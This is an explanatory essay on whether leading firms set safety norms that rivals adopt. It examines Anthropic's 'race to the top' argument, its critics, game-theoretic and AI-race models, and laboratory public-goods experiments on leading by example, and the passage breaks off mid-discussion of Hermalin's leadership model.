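# Do market leaders set the safety norms that other firms adopt?

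## The claim that safety norms come from the leading firms

Competing firms often end up with much the same safety practices. Sometimes the law requires them. In other cases, one firm adopts a practice, its competitors adopt it too, and after some years a company without it looks careless. Many people in business and public policy credit this mostly to the leading firms. They believe that whatever the largest or most advanced company does about safety, the others eventually do too.

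Some AI companies use this view to justify their strategy. They consider advanced AI dangerous but build it anyway, arguing that a company must be at or near the front of the field to affect how the rest of the industry handles the danger. If they are right, people who worry about AI have a reason to build it quickly, but that reason is much weaker if leadership matters little or only under special conditions.

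A market leader is the firm, or the two or three firms, with the largest share of a market or with its most advanced product. These may be different firms, since the company with the best AI model may have only a small fraction of the users. A follower is a competing firm that adopts, or declines to adopt, a practice after a leader has adopted it. A safety norm is a safety practice that most firms in an industry follow, or that others expect them to follow, whether or not a law requires it. The originator is whoever first devised the practice, which may be a university laboratory or a small competitor rather than the firm that spread it. A gatekeeper is a firm that others must go through to reach customers, and that can refuse those that do not meet its rules. In AI, frontier developers are companies whose models are among the most capable in existence.

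### The race to the top

The best-known defender of the claim is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls his theory of change the "Race to the Top". Anthropic would build AI carefully, lowering the risk from other companies' models as well as its own. He describes three channels. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can use. Its responsible practices attract talented staff, which pushes rivals to adopt similar practices. It also publishes detailed analyses of risk, which help the public oversee the industry.

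These channels require different things of the company that starts the practice. A published technique is useful to a rival whoever wrote it, provided it works and is practical to adopt. A risk analysis mainly influences governments and the press. Only the staffing channel involves competition between companies, and it is the one Amodei illustrates. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of some responsible practice, X. He asks each one who accepts to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. He reports that a similar effect sometimes occurs among customers and in the media.

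Two years earlier, Amodei had cited mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what is going on inside an AI model, as an example in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). Anthropic assigned one of its early teams to the subject under Chris Olah, a co-founder of both the company and the field, and funded the work for three or four years although it had no commercial use. Other companies then started interpretability teams, in Amodei's account some because they were inspired and some because they were afraid of looking less responsible than their competitors. Once rivals have copied a practice, he said, it no longer sets Anthropic apart, so the company has to find something new to do. He hopes that repeated rounds of this "bid up the importance of doing the right thing".

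This is testimony from an interested party, with no count of candidates, practices or rivals that changed course. Recruits' stated reasons may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have to show that they fit its culture. They may cite a safety practice for that reason, which leads the company they rejected to overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. On interpretability, Olah had led research at OpenAI before leaving to help found Anthropic, so at least one rival had an interpretability team before Anthropic existed.

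In early 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that Anthropic had often led on safety and caused others to follow. But he added, "Not always. Sometimes they do something great and we follow them" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

### Does a company have to be first?

The strong version of the claim is that only frontier developers can shape safety practice. OpenAI came close to this position in its 2018 Charter, where it wrote that it had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities to deal effectively with the social impact of artificial general intelligence, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". That sentence is about OpenAI's own effectiveness, but if the same were true of everyone, a regulator, a university or a firm well behind the frontier could not establish a norm that the leaders follow.

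The moderate version of the claim is that leading the market helps a firm set norms. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants its models to have, says that commercial success lets the company have a greater impact on policy and "industry norms". The company values listed in Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* include the ambition to keep setting the industry's bar for safety and to drive others to do likewise. In a footnote to the November essay, Amodei rejects the strong version, writing that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading, but "doesn't work quite as powerfully".

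The interpretability case fits the footnote better than the strong version of the claim. Anthropic had no public product when that work began, and OpenAI had far more users in November 2024, when Amodei described rivals copying the work.

One well-documented norm that began outside the leading group and that the leaders then adopted is enough to refute the strong version. The moderate version is compatible with any number of such cases, because the claim is that practices tend to spread further or faster when a leader adopts them than when a smaller firm does.

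Two related arguments often accompany the claim but are separate from it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) holds that safety researchers need frontier models to work on because some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers have to see how those methods behave as models grow. Askell and colleagues write that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Both arguments give a cautious company reasons to be at the frontier, but they could be sound even if no company ever copied another's safety practices, so they are not evidence that its rivals will become cautious.

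### The cost of staying in front

Amodei raises the main objection himself when he says that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic had already written in 2023 that it had to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology through its safety research, but also had to avoid falling so far behind that the research lost its value. OpenAI worried in its Charter about a late-stage race that left no time for precautions, and promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to general intelligence first and start assisting it.

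Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that a company that races toward superintelligence in order to lead on safety induces its rivals to run both races. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how safe the "top" is, and Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's "woefully inadequate". Amodei grants in a footnote that a company in second place keeps some of its pull, so the case for being first can rest only on the additional pull that first place gives. That has to be weighed against how much the company speeds up the field by taking the lead. Nobody has measured either quantity. A person could accept all of Amodei's claims about recruiting and still conclude that a close second is the better position.

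Amodei replies that Anthropic has many times given up revenue, or substantial parts of its lead, to act on its mission. As an example, he told the CFR audience that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, partly because it did not want to start a race. He believes that the delay had real commercial consequences and set the culture of the company. He did not say that any rival slowed down in response. This kind of restraint is awkward for the theory because it can lose a company the market position that is supposed to make others follow its example. Mowshowitz considers the wider record mixed, because Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and at other times doesn't.

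Some critics doubt that the leading firm should set safety norms at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf questions whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, since regulation is what rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. The objection has force even if Amodei is sincere, because a leader can weaken norms as well as strengthen them, and one that drops a precaution gives its rivals a reason to drop it too.

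### Three routes from one firm to an industry

A practice can spread by imitation, by a gatekeeper's demand or by codification, and a leader's position matters differently in each.

Imitation means that followers adopt a leader's practice without being forced to, because of customers, staff, reputation or conviction. The race to the top is mostly a theory of imitation. It is weakest for firms that do not care about safety, which may have no trouble hiring and may sell to customers who never ask about it. For some dangers, one such firm is enough to do the harm. Imitation out of fear for one's reputation also favours what outsiders can see, and a rival can match the existence of a team or a published policy more easily than the work behind it.

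A gatekeeper's demand leaves other firms less choice than a market leader's example does. Suppose a chain of shops sells its own brand of electric heaters and also stocks other makers' heaters. If the chain refuses any heater that lacks a particular cut-off switch, makers who depend on its shops will fit the switch whether or not they think it necessary. The chain can force this because it controls what its shops sell, and having the best heater would not give it that power. In AI, Anthropic may have the strongest public model, but OpenAI does not need Anthropic's permission to reach a customer.

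Codification means that a regulator or standards body turns an existing practice into a rule for everyone. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* calls for codification of safety frameworks, which are company policies on the model capabilities they treat as dangerous and the safeguards those capabilities trigger. Several leading developers had already published such frameworks; Anthropic calls its own a Responsible Scaling Policy. The company argues that a law would standardise the practice and prevent developers from withdrawing disclosures that were still voluntary. Part of this has since happened. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York now require frontier developers to publish both safety frameworks and system cards, which are reports on a model's capabilities and risks. Leading firms can influence codification by creating the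 practice that becomes the rule, and by lobbying for that rule or against a stricter one.

Amodei (2026) does not expect imitation to be enough. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, defines the race to the top as making safety "something on which AI companies compete" and proposes three steps for slowing AI development. Anthropic takes only the first step on its own, by giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, and Amodei calls on governments to require the same of its rivals. The other two steps need coordination across the industry and between countries.

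### Five questions for each case

Stories about leadership run several things together, and five questions pull them apart.

1. Who originated the practice? If a leader took it over from a supplier, an academic or a smaller competitor, the leader's contribution was distribution.
2. Who spread it, and by which route? A rule that followers obeyed because a gatekeeper or a regulator insisted is poor evidence for the power of example.
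3. How long did followers take? A lag of a few months can be consistent with a direct response to the leader. Over a decade, much else will have changed.
4. What would probably have happened anyway? Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, applies this to AI: similar safety frameworks at rival companies do not prove that Anthropic caused them, since all the companies faced the same regulatory pressure.
5. Was the resulting norm stricter or weaker? A stricter norm demands more protection than the industry would probably have reached without the leader's act, and a weaker norm demands less. A leader can spread a practice very successfully and leave people less safe, for instance by making a mild rule universal just as a regulator was preparing a severe one.

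The fourth question is the hardest, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without the leader's influence. The best available substitute is a comparison with firms or countries that the leader's act did not reach, or with the rate at which the practice was already spreading before the leader adopted it.

### Why famous successes mislead

Examples of an industry adopting a dominant firm's safety practice are weaker evidence for the claim than they look, because people remember the practices that spread. If nobody copied a leader's practice, little record of it remains beyond some old company documents.

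A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose leading firms adopted 50 safety practices and followers took up 10 of them, a success rate of 20 percent. If business histories record nine in ten of the successes and one in ten of the failures, a reader will find 9 successes and 4 failures and conclude that leaders succeed about 69 percent of the time.

A well-known firm also tends to get the credit for a practice that it took from an obscure originator and that other firms then copied. Unlike the originator, it has a press office and, later, an official history. It has every reason to claim the credit, and its rivals seldom dispute the claim.

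Testing the moderate version of the claim requires comparing the true figure of 20 percent for market leaders with the success rate of practices that began with small firms, professional bodies or regulators. If 20 percent of those practices also spread, leading the market made no difference. More examples of famous leaders cannot provide the rate for other practices, because they leave out every norm that began without a leader.

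## What economic models predict followers will do

Economic models differ on whether rivals spend more, the same or less on safety when a leading firm spends more. The models cannot show what a real industry did, but they help identify the facts that determine which response occurs, and many of those facts are on record.

The models come from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A firm's best reply is the choice that earns it the most, given what the other firms are doing. In an equilibrium, every firm is making its best reply, so no firm can gain by changing its choice alone.

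### An example with two firms

Suppose two firms sell similar products and the public barely tells them apart, so that an accident at one hurts sales at both. Each picks a level of safety effort, s1 for the leader and s2 for the follower. S is the total, s1 + s2, and each firm receives

12S − S²/2 − s²

where s is its own effort. The first two terms are the benefit of the industry's total effort, which both firms enjoy whoever made the effort. An extra unit of S is worth 12 − S, so each unit is worth less than the one before. The last term is the cost of the firm's own effort.

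The follower will raise s2 until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. It brings in 12 − S and costs 2·s2. Setting these equal gives the follower's best reply:

s2 = (12 − s1)/3

The leader's reply has the same form, and the two replies are consistent only when each firm chooses 3. The total is then 6, and each firm receives 72 − 18 − 9 = 45.

Now the leader moves to 6, perhaps out of conviction, and the follower's best reply drops to 2. The total still rises from 6 to 8, but the follower has offset a third of the leader's extra effort. The leader's payoff falls from 45 to 28, while the follower's rises to 60. The follower need not be hostile to safety to cut back, because the leader's effort makes the follower's own effort less valuable. If both firms had chosen 4, the total would also have been 8 and each would have received 48, the best they can do together. But neither will stay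 at 4 without some assurance that the other will too.

Next, let a firm that falls behind lose (3/2)(gap)², where the gap is the difference between the two efforts. Customers, recruits or journalists might impose such a penalty once they start comparing the firms. Each extra unit of effort now also saves the follower 3(s1 − s2) by narrowing the gap, and its best reply becomes

s2 = (12 + 2·s1)/6

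Both firms again start at 3, because there is no gap at that point. If the leader moves to 6, the follower now rises to 4.

Whether the follower raises or lowers its effort when the leader does more depends on the size of the penalty for lagging. If a laggard loses k(gap)², the follower's best response is s2 = (12 + (2k − 1)·s1)/(3 + 2k). One more unit of effort from the leader lowers the marginal value of the follower's own effort by 1 and raises the marginal penalty for lagging by 2k. The follower therefore does more if k is above 1/2, because the penalty outweighs the incentive to rely on the leader's effort, and less if k is below 1/2. When Amodei describes recruits telling rival companies why they turned them down, he is in effect claiming that k is large in the market for AI researchers.

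Even a heavy penalty does not produce full matching. With k at 10, the follower adds about 0.8 of a unit for each unit the leader adds. Leading also still lowers the leader's payoff. With the (3/2)(gap)² penalty, its move to 6 leaves it with 34 instead of 45. If it cared only about its own payoff and could commit first, it would choose about 3.5 with that penalty. Without the penalty it would choose about 2.2, deliberately doing less so that the follower does more.

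These predictions depend largely on two assumptions. The first is that the firms' safety efforts add up. If a single careless firm can do all the damage, the leader's extra effort can't substitute for the follower's, so the follower has no reason to cut back. The second is that outsiders can see the gap between the leader's safety and the follower's, so the penalty for lagging applies only to the visible part of safety.

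### When followers rely on the leader

The version without a penalty resembles a well-known model from environmental economics. *Global environmental problems* (Hoel, 1991) describes countries whose pollution mixes worldwide, so each benefits from every other country's cuts. One country acts as though it gains extra from every unit of pollution that anyone cuts. The others remain selfish, and all decide at the same time. The first country cuts more, the others cut less, and total pollution still falls.

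Followers can offset a large share of a leader's extra cuts even when each follower barely reacts. Sturm and Weimann (2004), in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, worked through the model for five countries. In the ordinary equilibrium, the leader cuts 30 units and the other four cut 47 each, for a total of 218. With the extra motive, the leader cuts 40 and the others cut 46 each, for a total of 224, so the leader's ten extra units raise the total by only six. If the leader is selfish and moves first, and the others can see its choice, it cuts about 18 instead of 30 because it can count on them to make up part of the shortfall, and the total falls to 211.

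Hoel also found that a unilateral cut can backfire if negotiations follow. The leader has already made some of the cuts it could have offered in the negotiations, and the eventual agreement can leave total cuts smaller than if it had waited. A firm that adopts an expensive safeguard shortly before its industry negotiates a common rule might face the same problem.

This result assumes that the other countries are selfish and fully informed. Hoel said explicitly that he was not asking whether one country's action might lead others to behave similarly. Because the model leaves out that kind of influence, its result is not evidence that setting an example has no effect.

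Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, gives a reason why even a selfish follower might respond to a leader. In the model, nobody is sure what it costs to cut pollution, but costs are similar across countries. One country pays to find out and learns that the cost is low. It can't prove this in words, but it can make a cut so large that only a low-cost country would choose to make it. The others conclude that their own costs are probably low and cut more. Similarly, a firm that introduces a safeguard and remains profitable could convince its rivals that the safeguard would cost them little. The effect weakens if costs differ between firms or if the leader's own information is poor.

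Brandt warns that when several countries could move first, the one that does is usually the most optimistic about how the others will respond, so it will probably be disappointed. The same selection effect should apply to companies whose strategy depends on being copied, which is a reason to discount their forecasts of their own influence.

Trade can also change whether followers raise or lower their emissions when a leader cuts. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, split a country's response to emissions cuts elsewhere into free riding, a shift of polluting production towards it, and the effect of changes in its income. When countries trade, cuts by some can lead others to cut out of self-interest. This happens through changes in prices and incomes, so it doesn't require followers to admire the leader.

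### When buyers pay for safety

In Hoel's model, countries all benefit from each other's emissions cuts. Much product safety, by contrast, mainly protects the buyer, so firms can sell it as a form of quality.

Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, modelled firms that decide whether to enter a market, then choose a quality level, then set a price. If two firms enter, one picks the highest quality available and the other picks a lower one, because identical products would lead to a price war that cuts both firms' profits to zero. With different qualities, the first firm can sell to richer customers and the second to poorer ones.

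In an example worked from their formulas, the richest customer earns three times as much as the poorest, and quality ranges from 1, which is no better than going without, to 2. If the leader sells quality 2, the follower earns the most by selling quality 1.25. Moving up to 1.9 would cut the follower's revenue by about 91 percent and the leader's by about 87 percent. If new technology raised the maximum quality to 3 and the leader moved there, the follower's best choice would rise only to 1.5. The follower improves in response to the leader, but the gap between them doubles. Both firms' revenue also rises, as it does in this model whenever the better product improves.

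A third firm changes the result. With three or more firms in the market, the one with the lowest quality sells nothing, so competition pushes them all to the top quality level and prices fall to zero. A third firm that foresees this stays out if entry costs anything. Shaked and Sutton assume that better quality costs nothing to produce and that the richest customer earns between two and four times as much as the poorest. They could not extend the two-firm result to markets with room for more firms.

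The model also applies only if customers can judge quality before they buy, and they often cannot judge safety. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the incentive to produce high quality*, shows that when customers cannot judge quality in advance, competition for market share can remove the price premium that makes high quality worth producing. Kranton suggests that industry associations may then be needed to set standards and punish firms that ignore them. In such a market, a leader may earn nothing extra by setting a good example, and a rival loses nothing by ignoring that example.

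A legal minimum on quality can lead the market leader to raise its own quality in response to a lower-quality rival. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) models a market in which the minimum forces the low-quality firm to improve. The high-quality firm already exceeds the minimum, but it raises its quality too, to regain some distance from its rival and soften price competition. All consumers gain in this model, and Ronnen notes that the case for a minimum is stronger for products such as safety equipment, whose benefits reach people other than the buyer.

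Ronnen's conclusion depends on firms competing on price. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, found that a mild minimum reduces total welfare when firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Pezzino extended the quantity-competition model to three firms and found that a higher minimum raises average quality and, if all the firms are domestic, lowers total welfare.

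### When a safeguard works only if others use it

Some safety practices do little for a firm that adopts them alone. For example, a secure way of passing messages between two networks works only if both ends support it. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, analysed goods that become more valuable to each user as more people use compatible ones. When users have to move to a new standard gradually, the early ones suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else. An industry can therefore stay with an old standard even though a new one would be better.

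A made-up case shows why a leader's size matters. Ten networks of equal size are considering a secure protocol. Switching costs a network 4.5, and it gains 1 for every other network that has switched. The first to switch loses 4.5 and the second would lose 3.5, so nobody follows, although each would gain 4.5 if all ten moved together. If one company owns five of the networks, converting all five costs it only 2.5 overall, and each remaining network then gains 0.5 by joining. The company makes a net gain as soon as one of them joins. It can start the process because of its share of the traffic, and a small firm with much better technology could not do so in this way.

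Farrell and Saloner also describe the opposite failure, which they call excess momentum. People who switch ignore the losses they impose on users left with the old system, so an industry can switch too readily. Rapid adoption therefore doesn't prove that a standard was worth adopting. None of this reasoning applies if a safeguard protects its user regardless of what others do, or if a cheap converter lets the old and new systems work together.

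### When the leader gains from a rule

A leader may also want strict rules because they hurt its competitors. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compare this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive out smaller ones. Raising rivals' costs doesn't require selling at a loss, and it can be profitable even if every rival survives, because rivals with higher costs produce less and the market price rises. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. Another is an industry-wide wage agreement, which costs small firms that rely on labour more than large firms that rely on machines. Bell's rules on the equipment that customers attached to its telephone lines may be an example of this strategy involving safety.

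Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small firms that take the market price as given. The strategy pays if it raises the price by more than it raises the dominant firm's average cost. With the dominant firm's output held fixed, the price rises by

ΔMC / (1 + ε/(εs(1 − σ)))

where ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' cost of making one more unit and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticities ε and εs measure how strongly customers and small firms respond to price. If the dominant firm has half the market and both elasticities are 1, a rule that adds 6 to the small firms' costs raises the price by 2. The dominant firm profits if complying costs it less than 2 per unit. If customers would leave at the slightest price increase, the strategy gains it nothing.

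The leader must have a way to impose the rule, whether through a regulator, a standards body or its own position as a gatekeeper, because rivals would not voluntarily adopt a practice designed to burden them. The leader's profit from the rule does not depend on whether it makes anyone safer. A leader that campaigns for strict regulation may be sincere, self-interested or both, and observers can't tell which from the campaign alone. Better evidence is whether the leader supports a rule that costs it more than it costs its rivals.

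A leader that develops a better safeguard may or may not want the law to require it. Puller (2006) separates two effects of innovating when a regulator may respond by tightening the standard. The innovator must meet the tougher standard too (the "ratchet" effect), but the standard also harms its rivals, who may find it harder to meet. Whether a firm wants to influence the standard depends on which effect is larger.

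A market leader can also cause regulation to be weaker. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming*, modelled two firms and a regulator preparing a minimum quality standard. If the high-quality firm can commit to its quality level before the regulator sets the standard, the regulator chooses a weaker one and society ends up worse off. The leader may then exceed the legal requirement partly because its early commitment lowered that requirement. The commitment must be hard to reverse, such as a factory built to a particular specification. A voluntary policy that the firm can rewrite the following year would be much less likely to have this effect, at least if the regulator understands how easily the firm could change it.

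### When firms are racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as disaster.

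Suppose all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the second team, where e is enmity. The second team will hold back as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), so s can be at most Δ/e, a limit that rises in proportion to the lead. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25 and runs a 75 percent risk of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity cuts the risk to 50 percent.

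This supports the case for being ahead, because a lead gives the leader room to be careful. Unlike in a race to the top, no other firm imitates that care. The model also complicates the idea that a cautious company should settle for a close second place, because a close second makes the leader cut its safety. A careful company that catches up therefore makes the race more dangerous unless its arrival also reduces enmity.

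Adding teams raises the risk when capabilities are public. With maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the average risk is 83 percent with two teams and 92 percent with five. Knowledge of capabilities can also raise the risk. When two teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, the risk is 75 percent, lower than when capabilities are public. This is a reason for caution about publishing how capable one's systems are, but the model does not include the sharing of safety techniques.

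These results come from a model of a single race in which only the winner's precautions matter. They would be a poor guide to a market where several firms keep selling competing models for years, or where a less careful company can still cause a disaster after the winner has finished. They would also change if some safety work improved products, since that work would not slow the leader down.

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, dropped the assumption that every team is equally placed. They simulated races among up to about 1,000 developers on a network in which linked developers compete with and can observe each other. Each developer either always takes precautions or never does. Precautions cost money and slow a developer down, but one that wins without them risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. At each step,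 a randomly chosen developer compares its earnings with those of a random neighbour. The more the neighbour has earned, the more likely the developer is to copy its approach.

In a short race where every developer competes with every other and careless developers work 1.5 times as fast, carelessness takes over when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent, even though everyone would be better off being safe. Arranging developers in a grid barely helps, but safe behaviour survives over much more of that range in a network where a few developers, the hubs, have far more links than the rest.

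Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some of the hubs always choose safety, regardless of payoff. In a short race, safety rose sharply as they converted the largest hubs, then more slowly, then levelled off. In a long race, converting the largest hub out of 1,000 was enough to make the whole population safe in most runs. This included cases where the risk was so low that faster development would have been better for society.

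Of these models, this one comes closest to the race to the top, but its rules make developers copy successful neighbours. It can therefore show which developers would matter most if firms behave this way, but it is not evidence that they do. Hubs are also influential because they add up their earnings from many contests, which makes them look successful to their neighbours. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of links, the advantage of the uneven network almost disappeared. A hub is the firm that competes with and is visible to the most others, which may not be the firm with the best technology. There are also far fewer than 1,000 frontier developers, and a real company that keeps losing money on safety may run out of it.

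### Predictions to check

The models disagree because they describe different markets, so the useful test of each is whether followers behaved as it predicts in the kind of market it describes.

| Circumstances | What followers should do | Model |
|---|---|---|
| All firms benefit from the leader's effort and nobody punishes laggards | Cut their own effort somewhat, while the total rises | Hoel |
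| Outsiders can see who lags and make it costly | Follow part of the way, fastest on visible practices | Two-firm example |
| Buyers can judge safety and will pay for it | Improve but stay below the leader, until a legal minimum narrows the gap | Shaked and Sutton; Ronnen |
| A safeguard works only if others have it | Wait, then adopt quickly once a firm with a large share has moved | Farrell and Saloner |
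| The leader can impose a rule that it meets more cheaply | Resist, then comply or shrink, while prices rise | Salop and Scheffman |
| The leader commits before the regulator acts | Meet a weaker legal minimum | Lutz and colleagues |
| One prize goes to the fastest firm | Threaten to cut precautions as they catch up, so that the leader cuts its own | Armstrong and colleagues |
| Firms copy successful rivals and a few firms are visible to most of the industry | Copy those firms, whether or not they have the best product | Cimpeanu and colleagues |

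## Laboratory experiments on leading by example

The models in the previous section assume how followers decide. Economists have also observed followers' decisions in the laboratory by paying people to play games in which one person goes first. These games have no customers, regulators or journalists, so if players follow a good example, they do so without pressure from any of these groups.

### The public-goods game

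Four players each hold 20 tokens. A token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it, or 0.4 to each of the four players if it goes into a common pot. Each token given therefore leaves the giver 0.6 worse off and the group as a whole 0.6 better off, so a selfish player gives nothing whatever the others do. Each player ends with 20 if everyone keeps everything and 32 if everyone gives everything. A player who keeps all 20 while the others give everything ends with 44, and the others end with 24 each.

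In the leader version, the experimenter picks one player at random to decide first and shows that choice to the other three, who then decide simultaneously. The payoffs stay the same, and the leader cannot reward or punish anyone. Unlike the two-firm example, the game has no penalty for lagging, and if all players care only about money, nobody gives.

### How much an example adds

Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023), in *Leading-by-example*, pooled the original data from 14 experiments, 11 of which also included groups without a leader. Players gave 38 percent of their tokens on average in groups without a leader and 51 percent in groups with one. The gap falls to 11 percentage points after adjusting for differences between the experiments. Leaders gave 60 percent of their tokens and followers gave 48 percent. Another meta-analysis, Eichenseer (2023), in *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*,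 found a similar ratio, with followers giving about 79 percent of what the leader gives.

The followers collect most of the gain. With these averages in the four-player game, each member of a leaderless group ends with about 24.6. In a group with a leader, each follower ends with about 26.7 and the leader with about 24.3. The leader ends with almost as much as a member of a leaderless group, but less than the followers.

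The effect of a leader also varies widely between experiments. *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* (Güth, Levati and colleagues, 2006) reports a typical experiment, in which groups of four played 16 rounds with 25 tokens a round. In the pooled data, its 14 leaderless groups gave 40 percent of their tokens and its 14 groups with a fixed leader gave 52 percent. But in three of the 11 experiments that compared groups with and without leaders, the groups with leaders gave less. The biggest gains, of 23 to 31 percentage points, came in the three experiments whose leaderless groups gave least. Where leaderless groups already gave more than half, having a leader changed contributions by between −8 and +5 points. Some of this pattern is probably chance, because leaders appear more effective when the leaderless groups happen to give little. An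 example may also help most where cooperation is poor.

Group size seems to matter too. In one of Eisenkopf and Kölpin's estimates, the gain from having a leader shrinks from about 17 points in groups of three to nothing in groups of six. They warn that few experiments used groups larger than four, and that the experiments with larger groups often changed the payoffs as well.

### First impressions and bad examples

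Gächter and Renner (2014), in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, studied why followers follow. They had 96 students in Erfurt play the 20-token game for ten rounds in fixed groups, half of which had a leader. They also paid players for accurate guesses about what the others would give.

In the first round, followers who saw a generous leader expected the other followers to be generous, and gave about as much as they expected the others to give. The leader's example worked largely by changing what followers believed about each other. From the second round on, followers had also seen what the others gave, which was better evidence. One more token from the leader raised a follower's guess about the other followers by 0.37 tokens, while one more token from the other followers in the previous round raised it by 0.52. A leader who starts badly therefore has trouble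 repairing the damage, because followers have already seen each other hold back. A bad example spreads in the same way, because it lowers both what each follower gives and what each expects the others to give.

Leaders in this experiment did not raise overall giving. Groups with a leader gave an average of 9.64 tokens and groups without one gave 10.24, a difference well within chance. Leaders gave more than their followers, and gave less once they noticed this.

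Evidence on whether a leader's effect lasts is mixed. In the pooled data, giving fell by about 0.9 percentage points a round in leaderless groups and 0.4 in groups with a leader, but this difference is not statistically significant if one of the 11 experiments is left out. The higher average giving in groups with a leader remains significant without that experiment. *Group leaders establish cooperative norms that persist in subsequent interactions* describes followers who kept copying the leader's cooperation in later decisions the leader could not see, which looks more like a norm than an attempt to please the leader.

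### When the choice is how much harm to do

Safety often means holding back from something profitable but harmful, which may feel different from giving to a shared pot. Moxnes and van der Heijden (2003) designed a game about holding back in *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment*, to study whether countries that cut pollution alone inspire others to do the same.

Each of five players divides 20 tokens between two projects. A token in the clean project pays its owner 0.4. A token in the harmful project pays its owner 0.7 but takes 0.1 from every player, including the owner. Moving a token from the clean project to the harmful one earns its owner 0.2 and costs the other four players 0.4 in total. Each player earns 4 a round if everyone chooses the harmful project and 8 if everyone chooses the clean one, but a player who alone chooses the harmful project earns 12.

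Moxnes and van der Heijden had twelve groups play ten rounds with a leader and ten without. Without a leader, players put a little over 17 of their 20 tokens into the harmful project. When a leader set a good example, followers put in 13 percent less, or about 15 tokens. The experimenters had secretly told the leaders to put in no more than 6 tokens, and the leaders put in about 3 on average. Followers therefore moved only about 15 percent of the way from the leaderless level to the leader's. This is much weaker than the 79 percent matching in the giving games, although these leaders also set a more extreme example than most people would.

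Van der Heijden and Moxnes (2000) let leaders choose for themselves in a companion experiment, *Leadership and following in a public bad experiment*. In nine groups, leaders put 15.9 tokens into the harmful project and followers 16.2, so leaders set hardly any example. For each token a leader cut, each follower cut about 0.28, but the leader needed each follower to cut 0.5 to break even.

The experimenters then changed the payoffs so that holding back cost the leader nothing. Leaders now put in 12.3 tokens, less than before but far from zero, even though putting in less would have earned them money if it had any influence on the followers. Followers responded about half as strongly to these leaders, though that difference could be chance. On average followers put in 16.3 tokens, much as before, so the leaders' better behaviour did not make the group safer.

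### Leaders with power

Güth and colleagues gave some leaders the right to exclude others from the group, and giving rose more than it did when leaders only set an example. Gürerk and colleagues tested leaders who could reward or punish individual members. Each power raised giving more than an example did, and adding an example to either power raised it no further.

Groups seldom create such leaders voluntarily. When Güth and colleagues let groups decide whether to have a leader, only a minority managed to appoint one, although groups with leaders earned much more. Eichenseer found that few members are willing to lead, which is unsurprising because followers gain more than leaders do.

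Inequality between members may weaken an example. Yu and Kocher (2020) ran a version of the game in which the pot paid some members 0.8 per token and others 0.4. A leader raised average giving only from 36 to 43 percent. Real firms also differ in how much they gain from each other's caution, and a follower can always explain away the leader's example by assuming that the leader has more to gain.

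### When the leader knows more

Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, argues that rational people may follow a leader who has a reason to mislead them if the leader makes a sacrifice, which can be believable when words are not.

In a small example based on the model, three workers share their team's output equally. Each unit of effort produces output worth v, and an effort of e costs the worker e²/2. A worker who knows v chooses an effort of v/3, because that is the worker's share of what one more unit produces. If only the leader knows v, the others have no reason to believe an announcement that it is high, because the leader gets a third of whatever they produce and so wants them to think it is high.

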